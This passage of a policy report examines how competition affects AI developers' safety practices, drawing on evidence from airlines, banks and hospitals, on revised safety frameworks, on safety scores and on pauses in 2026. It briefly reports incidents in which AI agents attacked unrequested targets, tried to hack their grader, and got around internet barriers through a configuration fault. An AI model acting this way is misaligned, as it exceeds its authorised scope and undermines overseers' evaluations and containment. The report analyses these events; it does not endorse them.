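The effect was largest among the smaller airlines, with no clear effect among the biggest. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money in a bad year, or that the FAA may watch them more closely. The accident figures are too imprecise to confirm this difference by size, but reports of less serious incidents show it clearly. At the smaller airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents.

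In a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen found that airlines were safest when their profits were either well above or well below recent levels, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Managers who are close to a financial target may be the most tempted to save on safety, perhaps without realising it. If so, a struggling company is not necessarily the most dangerous one.

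Neither study measures competition itself, since profits also fall in a recession. Rose states that her results are not an argument for or against deregulation. They do suggest that more rivals could make AI less safe by leaving developers with less money to spare. That would affect a start-up that depends on its next funding round more than a division of a profitable technology firm.

### Banks with more or less to lose

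Bank regulators have long worried that competition makes banks reckless. A bank licence is valuable when the bank has few competitors because it brings years of high profits, which the owners lose if the bank fails. When deposits are insured at a fixed premium, the insurer bears much of the remaining loss.

Suppose a gamble has a 50 per cent chance of earning a bank $20 million and a 50 per cent chance of ruining it. A bank with $50 million of future profits to protect will refuse. If competition cuts those profits to $10 million, its owners will do better on average by accepting.

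Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this mechanism to explain why American banks ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s, after deposit insurance had worked well for most of its first 50 years. Using data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, Keeley argued that stronger competition had reduced the value of banks' licences, and that banks responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital.

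Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, described the evidence for this view as "mixed" and showed that, in theory, competition can also make banks safer, because lower interest rates give borrowers less reason to take risks. Suppose a company borrows $100 and can invest it in a safe project that returns $120, or in a risky one that returns $130 half the time and nothing otherwise. If competing banks ask for $105 back, the safe project leaves the company $15 and the risky one an average of $12.50. If a monopoly bank asks for $115, the safe project leaves only $5 and the risky one an average of $7.50. The company then does better on average by choosing the risky project, and it defaults on its loan half the time.

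*Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) extends an earlier model to banks that compete for both loans and deposits and can also hold riskless assets. The extended model again predicts that competition makes banks less likely to fail. But a bank with less competition can charge more interest, which gives it more income to cover losses when only some of its loans go bad, so the overall effect of competition is uncertain even in theory.

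Keeley's mechanism applies to AI more easily, because AI companies also cannot lose more than they have. A developer worth more than a trillion dollars has a lot to protect. However, a bank sheltered from competition can keep its future profits by doing nothing unusual, while an AI developer that does the same may lose them to a rival. The developer's high value could therefore make it hurry, if investors are paying for the chance that it wins. Boyd and de Nicoló's mechanism has no obvious counterpart in AI, since there is little reason to think that high prices lead customers to use AI more dangerously.

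### Hospitals competing at fixed prices

In the 1990s, English hospitals negotiated prices with the public bodies that bought care for patients. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that hospitals with more competitors reduced waiting times, which buyers could see, but had more deaths after heart attacks, which were harder for buyers to observe.

In 2006, the government gave patients in England a choice of hospital while paying hospitals a fixed price for each treatment. Hospitals could no longer compete for patients on price, so they had to compete on quality. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper and colleagues, 2011) and *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) both found that heart attack deaths fell more after the reform in areas with many hospitals than in areas with few.

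Ambulance crews usually decide where heart attack patients go, so critics have questioned whether patient choice could have saved them. The usual reply is that heart attack deaths reflect how well the whole hospital is run, including the departments that do compete for patients.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

AI currently resembles the English hospitals of the 1990s more than those after 2006, because nobody fixes the price and buyers can compare prices and capability scores much more easily than safety. A fixed price would probably not help by itself, because developers would still compete on capability.

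Customers can observe some kinds of safety, however. A company whose coding assistant deletes its files will notice and may switch to another supplier. Competition could therefore make AI products more reliable in everyday use while developers neglect rare or hidden dangers.

Airline passengers react surprisingly little even to accidents they know about. In one study that Rose reviews, airlines lost a total of 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic over the four months after a fatal crash, and most of the effect was over within two months. A DC-10 crash in Chicago killed 273 people in 1979, but passengers did not systematically avoid that type of plane over the following months. The manufacturer's shares fell by about 10 per cent in four days and by another 10 per cent when the FAA grounded all DC-10s. Rose thinks investors may have been reacting to the regulator more than to any damage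 to the company's reputation.

An airline bears part of the losses from a crash, because its own customers and crew are on board and its insurer raises the premium afterwards. A bank with insured deposits can pass much more of its losses to others. AI developers are like airlines when a product fails its users, but more like banks when the harm is large enough to bankrupt them and falls on the public.

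The biggest difference between airlines and AI developers is regulation. American AI developers have no equivalent of the FAA's aircraft certification and inspections, and the White House Accord is voluntary. Aviation therefore gives little reason to expect safety to keep improving if AI companies compete harder under the present rules.

Conditions in AI are closer to those in structural biology. Hill and Stein expect competition to reduce quality when researchers agree on which projects are most valuable, when they lose a lot by coming second, and when more time produces better work. AI developers largely agree on which capabilities are valuable, and they lose something by being late. Whether more time makes their models safer depends on the kind of work. Testing for known dangers improves steadily with effort, but controlling an AI that is more capable than people might require a breakthrough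 that extra months do not guarantee.

### Rare disasters and short-lived models

These studies were possible because failures were common enough to count. Rose's airline data contain nearly 1,000 accidents, about 120 of them fatal, yet her main result was only just detectable. Several earlier studies with smaller samples found no relationship. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and people would want to act before enough had occurred to study.

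Researchers can count smaller incidents instead of accidents, but this measure depends on honest reporting. In the airline data, international flights had at most 5 per cent as many reported incidents as comparable domestic ones, although their accident rate was higher. Rose suspects this was partly because the FAA found it harder to detect unreported incidents abroad. She also notes that careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents. An AI developer that publishes every failure could likewise look less safe than one that publishes none.

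A plane crash also leaves other airlines able to operate. After the 1979 crash, the shares of airlines that did not fly DC-10s were unaffected. A catastrophe caused by one AI developer could harm every developer, and in the models described earlier, such shared danger does not necessarily make each company more careful. None of these four fields has data on that situation.

Airlines also had decades to learn from their mistakes, and Rose found that those with more operating experience had fewer fatal accidents. AI developers replace their main models every few months, so they have little time to discover one model's faults before releasing the next. A more capable model may also fail in ways its predecessors could not, so a developer's past record is a poorer guide to its future safety than an airline's.

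## How developers have changed their safety rules and release plans under competition

AI developers have been publishing safety rules for about three years and have revised them several times while competing with one another. They have also rushed some models to market and held others back. This record covers only a few companies, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. There are also no decades of accident statistics for AI.

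### How safety frameworks spread

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic started the practice in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy committed Anthropic, for example, to add stronger protection against misuse and theft if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon. It grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because the models that would need them were still several generations away. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures could not keep up.

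OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) credits the RSP with encouraging both. In footnotes to the second version of its framework, OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced how it chooses which risks to track.

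Anthropic's other example is more persuasive, because copying a written policy takes little effort. Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content, to meet its ASL-3 standard, which it put into effect in May 2025. It reports that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons. Classifiers use computing power and can turn away innocent customers, so companies give something up by adopting them.

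However, governments were also pressing developers to adopt safety policies. Britain asked leading developers to publish theirs before its AI safety summit in November 2023. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. Anthropic also counts these laws as a success for the RSP, on the grounds that voluntary policies helped to inform them. That may be right, but with both influences present, it is hard to tell how much developers were following a rival's example and how much they were anticipating regulation.

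### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a careful company at the frontier can raise standards at all the others, which he calls a "race to the top". According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), rivals can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they have to match its responsible practices to hire the same people. Its published risk analyses also help the public oversee the whole industry, he argues.

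Amodei's most concrete example is hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This mechanism depends on rivals because engineers who care about safety can put more pressure on their employer if another company would hire them. Competition for staff could therefore raise safety investment even while competition for customers lowers it. But the evidence for this mechanism is mostly Amodei's recollection. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but points out that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much it matters.

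The main objection is that even a careful developer adds to the number of developers. Amodei concedes that his strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Thezvi concludes that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, which is a bad tradeoff for anyone who thinks even the best current safety practices are inadequate.

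Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much a careful newcomer would have to improve safety to offset the risk added by its own entry. In the model, going from two racing developers to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 per cent. The chance falls back to 53.6 per cent if all three then raise the share of their computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The newcomer would therefore have to bring about a fivefold increase in that share across the industry.

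The comparison is harsh on Anthropic if somebody else would have taken its place. Its founders came from OpenAI and might have sped up OpenAI had they stayed, and investors might have given the same money to a less careful start-up. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Thezvi agrees that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says it doesn't always. Nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic, so the race to the top remains a plausible but unproven argument for entering the race. It is somewhat better supported as a description of what happened to classifiers and written policies afterwards.

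### Rules that depend on what rivals do

By February 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all changed their safety rules to take competitors' actions into account. Google DeepMind did so a year earlier, when it revised its Frontier Safety Framework. It said that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every developer of similarly capable models adopts them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. For example, Google's expensive security against theft does not stop a hostile government from getting a capability if that government can steal an equally capable model from a careless rival.

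OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, is more specific. Its framework covers severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

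If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Finally, it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and provide evidence that they are. OpenAI presents this last condition as a way to avoid a race to the bottom.

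The condition slows such a race but does not rule it out. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, and three developers with the same clause each scored 80. If a fourth released a dangerous model with safeguards that scored 40, each of the three could drop to 41 and still be more protective than the fourth. Each might also be right that its own change added little risk, even though the three changes together added a lot. With more developers, it is also more likely that at least one will start such a race.

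The harm OpenAI's clause could do depends on the type of danger. Terrorists who can already get help from an unprotected model gain little from a second one, so strict safeguards at OpenAI would drive away customers without stopping many attacks. Loss of control is different because each poorly controlled model adds a danger of its own. The clause uses the same wording for both dangers and leaves the company to judge the overall risk.

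Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI does not use the clause. Its internal Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions do not apply to that judgement, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. The clause is at least stricter than having no rule, which is another way a company could respond to a careless rival.

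### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic made the largest change. In version 3.0 of its RSP, published in February 2026, it removed the commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. The first reason Anthropic gives is that it is hard to know when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

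Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But it found that governments moved slowly and had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. It also concluded that the strictest requirements were very hard for one company to meet alone and might be impossible without collective action. It cites a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

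Some of these explanations would apply even to a monopolist, which would have just as much trouble interpreting a biology test or stopping a foreign intelligence service. But a monopolist could wait until it had solved the problem without losing its position. The new policy makes the competitive argument more directly. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a passage from it in which Anthropic argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards.

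Anthropic's argument holds in some of the models described earlier but not in others. In Armstrong's race, only the winner's precautions matter, so if a careful leader drops out, a less careful developer can win. In Gan's model, the developers are equally careful, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent if one of them nearly stops its research. The argument therefore depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Many people at Anthropic presumably believe that it is, but any developer could claim the same.

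Anthropic replaced the pledge with two lists, one of measures it plans to take whatever others do and one of more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The reports must describe any gap between what Anthropic does and what it recommends for everyone, and outside experts will review them in certain circumstances. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Armstrong's model, too, a developer can take precautions without losing the race only if it has a lead.

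How big a change this was depends on how firm the old promise had been. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, say the earlier policy contained a commitment to pause. An Anthropic insider points out in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the RSP had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones, but admits that people could easily get the impression of something more binding. One commenter on the essay quotes an earlier article on if-then commitments, which said that developers would delay a model "if needed", and thinks it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

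Rivals may have got the same impression as the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, whether firms stop depends on how likely each thinks the other is to be willing to stop. A company that withdraws a promise before having to keep it gives rivals less reason to trust it, even if its reasons are honest. Anthropic did explain the change openly, though, and a promise nobody expected it to keep would not have been worth much either.

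### Hurried releases

Competition has often affected companies' actual release decisions as well as the intentions set out in their frameworks. Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google had been holding back its own chatbots, partly because it had more reputation to lose. In January 2023, The New York Times reported that Google planned to speed up its fairness and ethics reviews of products and to reconsider how much risk it would accept in releasing AI. This is one of the clearest examples of a developer loosening its checks because of a rival.

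OpenAI declared its own code red in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. His response shows how quickly a rival can change a developer's priorities, but delaying advertising costs revenue and does not make a model less safe.

DeepSeek's R1, a cheap and capable open-weight model from January 2025, had a less obvious effect on releases. Altman welcomed the new competitor and announced that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini 11 days after R1, but that was more or less on schedule. Three days before R1 came out, Altman had written that outside safety researchers had tested o3-mini and that it would be ready in a couple of weeks. R1 may have hurried other products.

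Reports of shorter testing are more worrying. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, down from months. OpenAI's new framework appeared shortly afterwards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In the framework, OpenAI says it can now release better models more often and needs evaluations that keep pace. It therefore relies on automated tests for every covered model and adds slower expert investigations when they seem necessary.

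Developers can spend fewer days on testing without testing less, because a computer can repeat a standard test far faster than a person can. But automated tests mainly find problems that somebody has already thought of. Experts may need weeks to discover unexpected abilities, and competition seems most likely to shorten this part of testing.

### Six months of pauses

The second half of 2026 offers some evidence in the other direction. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack the system that graded their performance. Several developers then slowed down or held something back, at least briefly.

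The table lists the main cases alongside some models that rivals released around the same time. The dates for rival releases up to the end of September come from reports by 9to5Mac, AFP, Reuters and 9to5Google.

| Date in 2026 | What a developer held back | What rivals released |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 18 August | OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model and announced a two-week pause in part of its training | xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August) |
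| 31 August | Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (from 3 September) |
| 15 September | Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spoke of delaying a Muse model over safety and security | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
| After 20 September | OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | Claude Opus 5.5 and, with limited access, Google's Gemini 4 Argon (30 September) |
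| 28 September | News broke that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Four Gemini 4 models from Google (mid-October to 18 November) |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model until January | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (earlier in November) |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites two reasons for the company's slowdown in August, the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It describes the pause as the company's first in response to safety concerns.

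According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, only on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that product work and most research continued. The new monitoring may set OpenAI back more than the pause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimates that it requires about 20 per cent more computing power. If that figure applied to all of OpenAI's work, the company would get about 17 per cent less done with the same number of chips.

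Anthropic did not immediately follow when OpenAI first slowed work on Astra. A week later, on 14 August, it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that this reversed the companies' roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed that it had halted evaluations and paused training environments, but it released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day.

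OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration fault to get around the barriers between it and the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, for 11 days by its own account. Eight days after the incident, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that OpenAI held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

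### Whether the rules worked

The August pause tested OpenAI's framework. If a model reached the Critical level, the 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development until it had decided on suitable safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards for release. The first organisations got access two days later.

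In one sense the rule worked, because OpenAI slowed down and added protection before releasing the model. eWeek reports that Alan Chan of GovAI said the slowdown broadly fitted OpenAI's published framework. But OpenAI decided for itself what protection was enough, and it was rewriting the framework at the time. In 2025, it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

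OpenAI's safety staffing was also in dispute that summer. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for its framework in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper was right, OpenAI weakened one part of its safety work a few weeks before it strengthened another. Outsiders could see the pause much more easily than the staffing.

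### What restraint cost

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said at the end of November that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had acted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. eWeek quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying in August that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race".

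OpenAI's two pauses did fairly little visible harm. They lasted 25 days in total, about half of the seven weeks that the median model has spent at the top of Epoch AI's index. GPT-6 Astra still took first place when it came out after the first pause. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra as planned, but in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was roughly level with Anthropic's best model. Its customers therefore had to wait only weeks for a better model, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how much further ahead the company would have been without the pauses.

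Rivals also cannot tell from a shelved release whether development has stopped. OpenAI could still learn from the model or use it internally, and Fudenberg and Koh's work on hidden models suggests that this makes restraint harder to trust. According to InfoCom, TechCrunch was still asking OpenAI by 1 December whether its training pause was over. OpenAI's own account, however, implied that the pause had ended around the beginning of October.

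Anthropic's delay of its next model is the clearest case of unilateral restraint. Amodei says that no incident caused it. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It also now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model that advances the frontier to help develop its successors, except for safety research.

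Amodei calls the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also close to the median lead of seven weeks. But the delay slows Anthropic down by much less than it has recently sped up. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the evaluator METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of the year, it would still advance almost 1.8 times as fast as before. In practice, the delay affects only pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and other work continues.

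Anthropic was also in a good position to wait. It had released Fable 5.2 earlier in the month and raised $81 billion from its stock market listing 11 days before the announcement. Its shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei published his essay. Investors may have welcomed the caution, but newly listed shares can move a lot for many reasons. A start-up short of money might have fared differently if it had announced a delay.

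### Incidents, regulation and competition at the same time

These events show that a developer will sometimes slow down even when its rivals don't have to, but they are weak evidence about how long it would hold back. The longest delay so far is six weeks, while the common rule in Gan's model lengthened the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69.

Restraint is also hard to separate from self-interest. After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI had its reputation and its treatment by regulators to protect. American lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026), and a company that paused voluntarily could hope for milder rules. Anthropic announced its delay in an essay that asked Congress to impose limits on everyone, so the delay also strengthened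 its case for a law that would bind its rivals.

There is also no clear sign that one developer's restraint caused another's. Anthropic disclosed its first pauses after OpenAI announced one, which looks like the response Fudenberg and Koh would predict. But Anthropic and Meta had their own security incidents that summer, so all three companies may have been reacting to similar problems. Amodei argued in September that every frontier developer should act as though the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. If developers take that advice, an accident at one company could make the others more careful. Analyzing each developer's incentives separately would leave out this effect.

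Google comes closest to a comparison case, because it released four Gemini 4 models while OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The timing doesn't show that Google was taking advantage of the delay, since it may have planned those releases months earlier, and its models may have passed tests that OpenAI's failed. To learn more, outsiders would need to know what each developer had intended to release before its rivals slowed down and how much testing it cut or added afterwards, but companies rarely publish this information.

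## Safety practice compared across kinds of developer

The pauses of 2026 are too few to show whether some kinds of company are reliably more careful than others. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have scored developers' safety practices. Their scores offer a rough test of whether start-ups do better than large firms, and whether companies with a public mission do better than ordinary ones.

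### How researchers score developers

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and grouped it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best on the US scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The table compares the results with those of the previous edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

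| Company | Kind of company | Legal form | Score, winter 2025 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start-up, US | Public benefit corporation with a trust | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Start-up, US | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a large firm, US | Ordinary company | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Large firm, US | Ordinary company | 1.10 | 1.32 |
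| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Start-up, China | Ordinary company | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a large firm, China | Ordinary company | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX since February 2026, US | Ordinary company since May 2024 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Start-up, China | Ordinary company | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Start-up, France | Ordinary company | Not included | 0.33 |

Anthropic scored 2.66, a C+, and no company did better in either edition. Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower in the second. Small changes mean little, though, because the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military work, and one reviewer was new.

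Other studies cover more companies but a narrower range of practices. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the written policies of 12 developers for SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54 per cent. The scores predate February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.

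In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept eight promises, most of them made in 2023. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83.3 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 76.7 and Microsoft 73.3. The average was 53, and Apple was last with 13.3. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so the gaps between the top four companies are one question each.

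*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they publish about their models, including the training data, the computing power and how people use the finished product. IBM got 95 points, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each. The average fell from 58 to 40 in a year, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Part of the fall may be due to stricter criteria for several indicators, which Stanford CRFM describes in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

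### Scores for what companies publish

All four studies depend heavily on what companies disclose. Stelling and colleagues scored written promises, whether or not the company kept them. Wang and colleagues gave a point only if they found a public document from the company showing it had done what the question asked. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

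The institute also sent each company a questionnaire. The five that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, received the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to reward, and taking part itself counts as an indicator. xAI answered the previous questionnaire but not this one, which may explain some of the fall in its score from 1.17 to 0.65.

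These studies also don't measure safety investment directly. The institute has a few figures on funding for outside researchers. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to an independent research fund, and Google DeepMind's own fund gives out between $5 million and $15 million a year. The institute found no such programme at Meta, although Meta could easily afford one. The companies' internal spending on safety must be far higher, but the amounts are unknown.

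### Start-ups and divisions of large firms

If Rose's finding about airline profits carries over to AI, a division of a profitable firm should be safer than a start-up that is short of money. However, a large firm has other departments that want the new model in their products, and a small company can stop work more easily when its researchers are worried.

The scores don't support either account, because the result depends on how xAI is classified. In the 2026 index, the five companies whose only business is AI average 1.32, and the four that belong to larger firms, including xAI, average 1.21. But SpaceX had owned xAI for only four months when the institute stopped collecting evidence. If xAI is grouped with the AI-only companies instead, they average 1.21 and the remaining three average 1.40.

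Averages also don't show how much the start-ups differ: Anthropic ranked first and Mistral last. Comparing two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba, is slightly cleaner because they face the same national laws and both release open-weight models. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba, which is much larger, scored 0.87.

Following one company over time avoids some of these problems. xAI lost 0.52 points between the two editions, a period in which it went from a start-up to part of SpaceX. But DeepSeek lost 0.55 points without a comparable change of owner, so xAI's drop is not clear evidence against large firms.

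### Whether large firms are careful because they have more to lose

A company like Google has more to lose from a large accident than a start-up, which could go bankrupt before paying as much in damages. Google also has a reputation that supports many other products. Its reluctance to release a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared is consistent with these incentives.

The White House study gives some support to the view that larger developers have better safety practices. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all with at least 60 per cent. Four of these are among the largest companies in the world. The other ten developers averaged no more than about 42 per cent.

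But Apple, which has about as much to lose as anyone, scored lowest. It had signed only five months before Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, and they found that earlier signatories generally scored higher. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers share safety information. Some of the 30 questions are about such a forum, so membership probably earned them a few points directly.

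Large firms seem to do best on procedures that they also need for their other businesses. The Future of Life Institute's staff rated 29 aspects of each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, but Meta was the only company to get any credit for training its staff in how to report problems. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Amazon's safety policy 58 per cent overall and Anthropic's 82, but Amazon's section on the physical security of its data centres was particularly strong.

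A developer with good procedures can still behave badly. The institute's reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a former employee from criticising the company, and for other attempts to suppress dissent. They also cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. A penalty of that size could put a young company out of business, but Meta can pay it. Having more to lose makes a firm careful only about losses that are large relative to its size.

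The claim has also become harder to test because Anthropic and OpenAI are now valuable enough to have about as much to lose as some larger rivals.

### Mission, staff and legal form

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. An ordinary company's directors may feel obliged to choose profit over safety when the two conflict.

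Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust of five people with no financial stake in the company. The Trust can appoint and remove a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. A large enough majority of shareholders can change this arrangement, and the majority required increases as the Trust becomes more powerful.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a subsidiary to raise money that capped investors' returns. In December 2024, it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after outside opposition, and completed a different reorganisation in October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and held shares worth about $130 billion when the reorganisation was completed. A Foundation committee oversees safety and security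 across the business.

The scores appear to fit the theory well. The only two companies with these arrangements came first and second in both editions of the institute's index, and in the opposite order in the White House study.

The match between legal structure and safety grades in the index is partly circular, because the institute counts legal structure as a safety practice, but the effect is small. The letter grades in the five areas other than governance average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind. That puts OpenAI only about a tenth of a point ahead of Google DeepMind, which is a division of an ordinary company.

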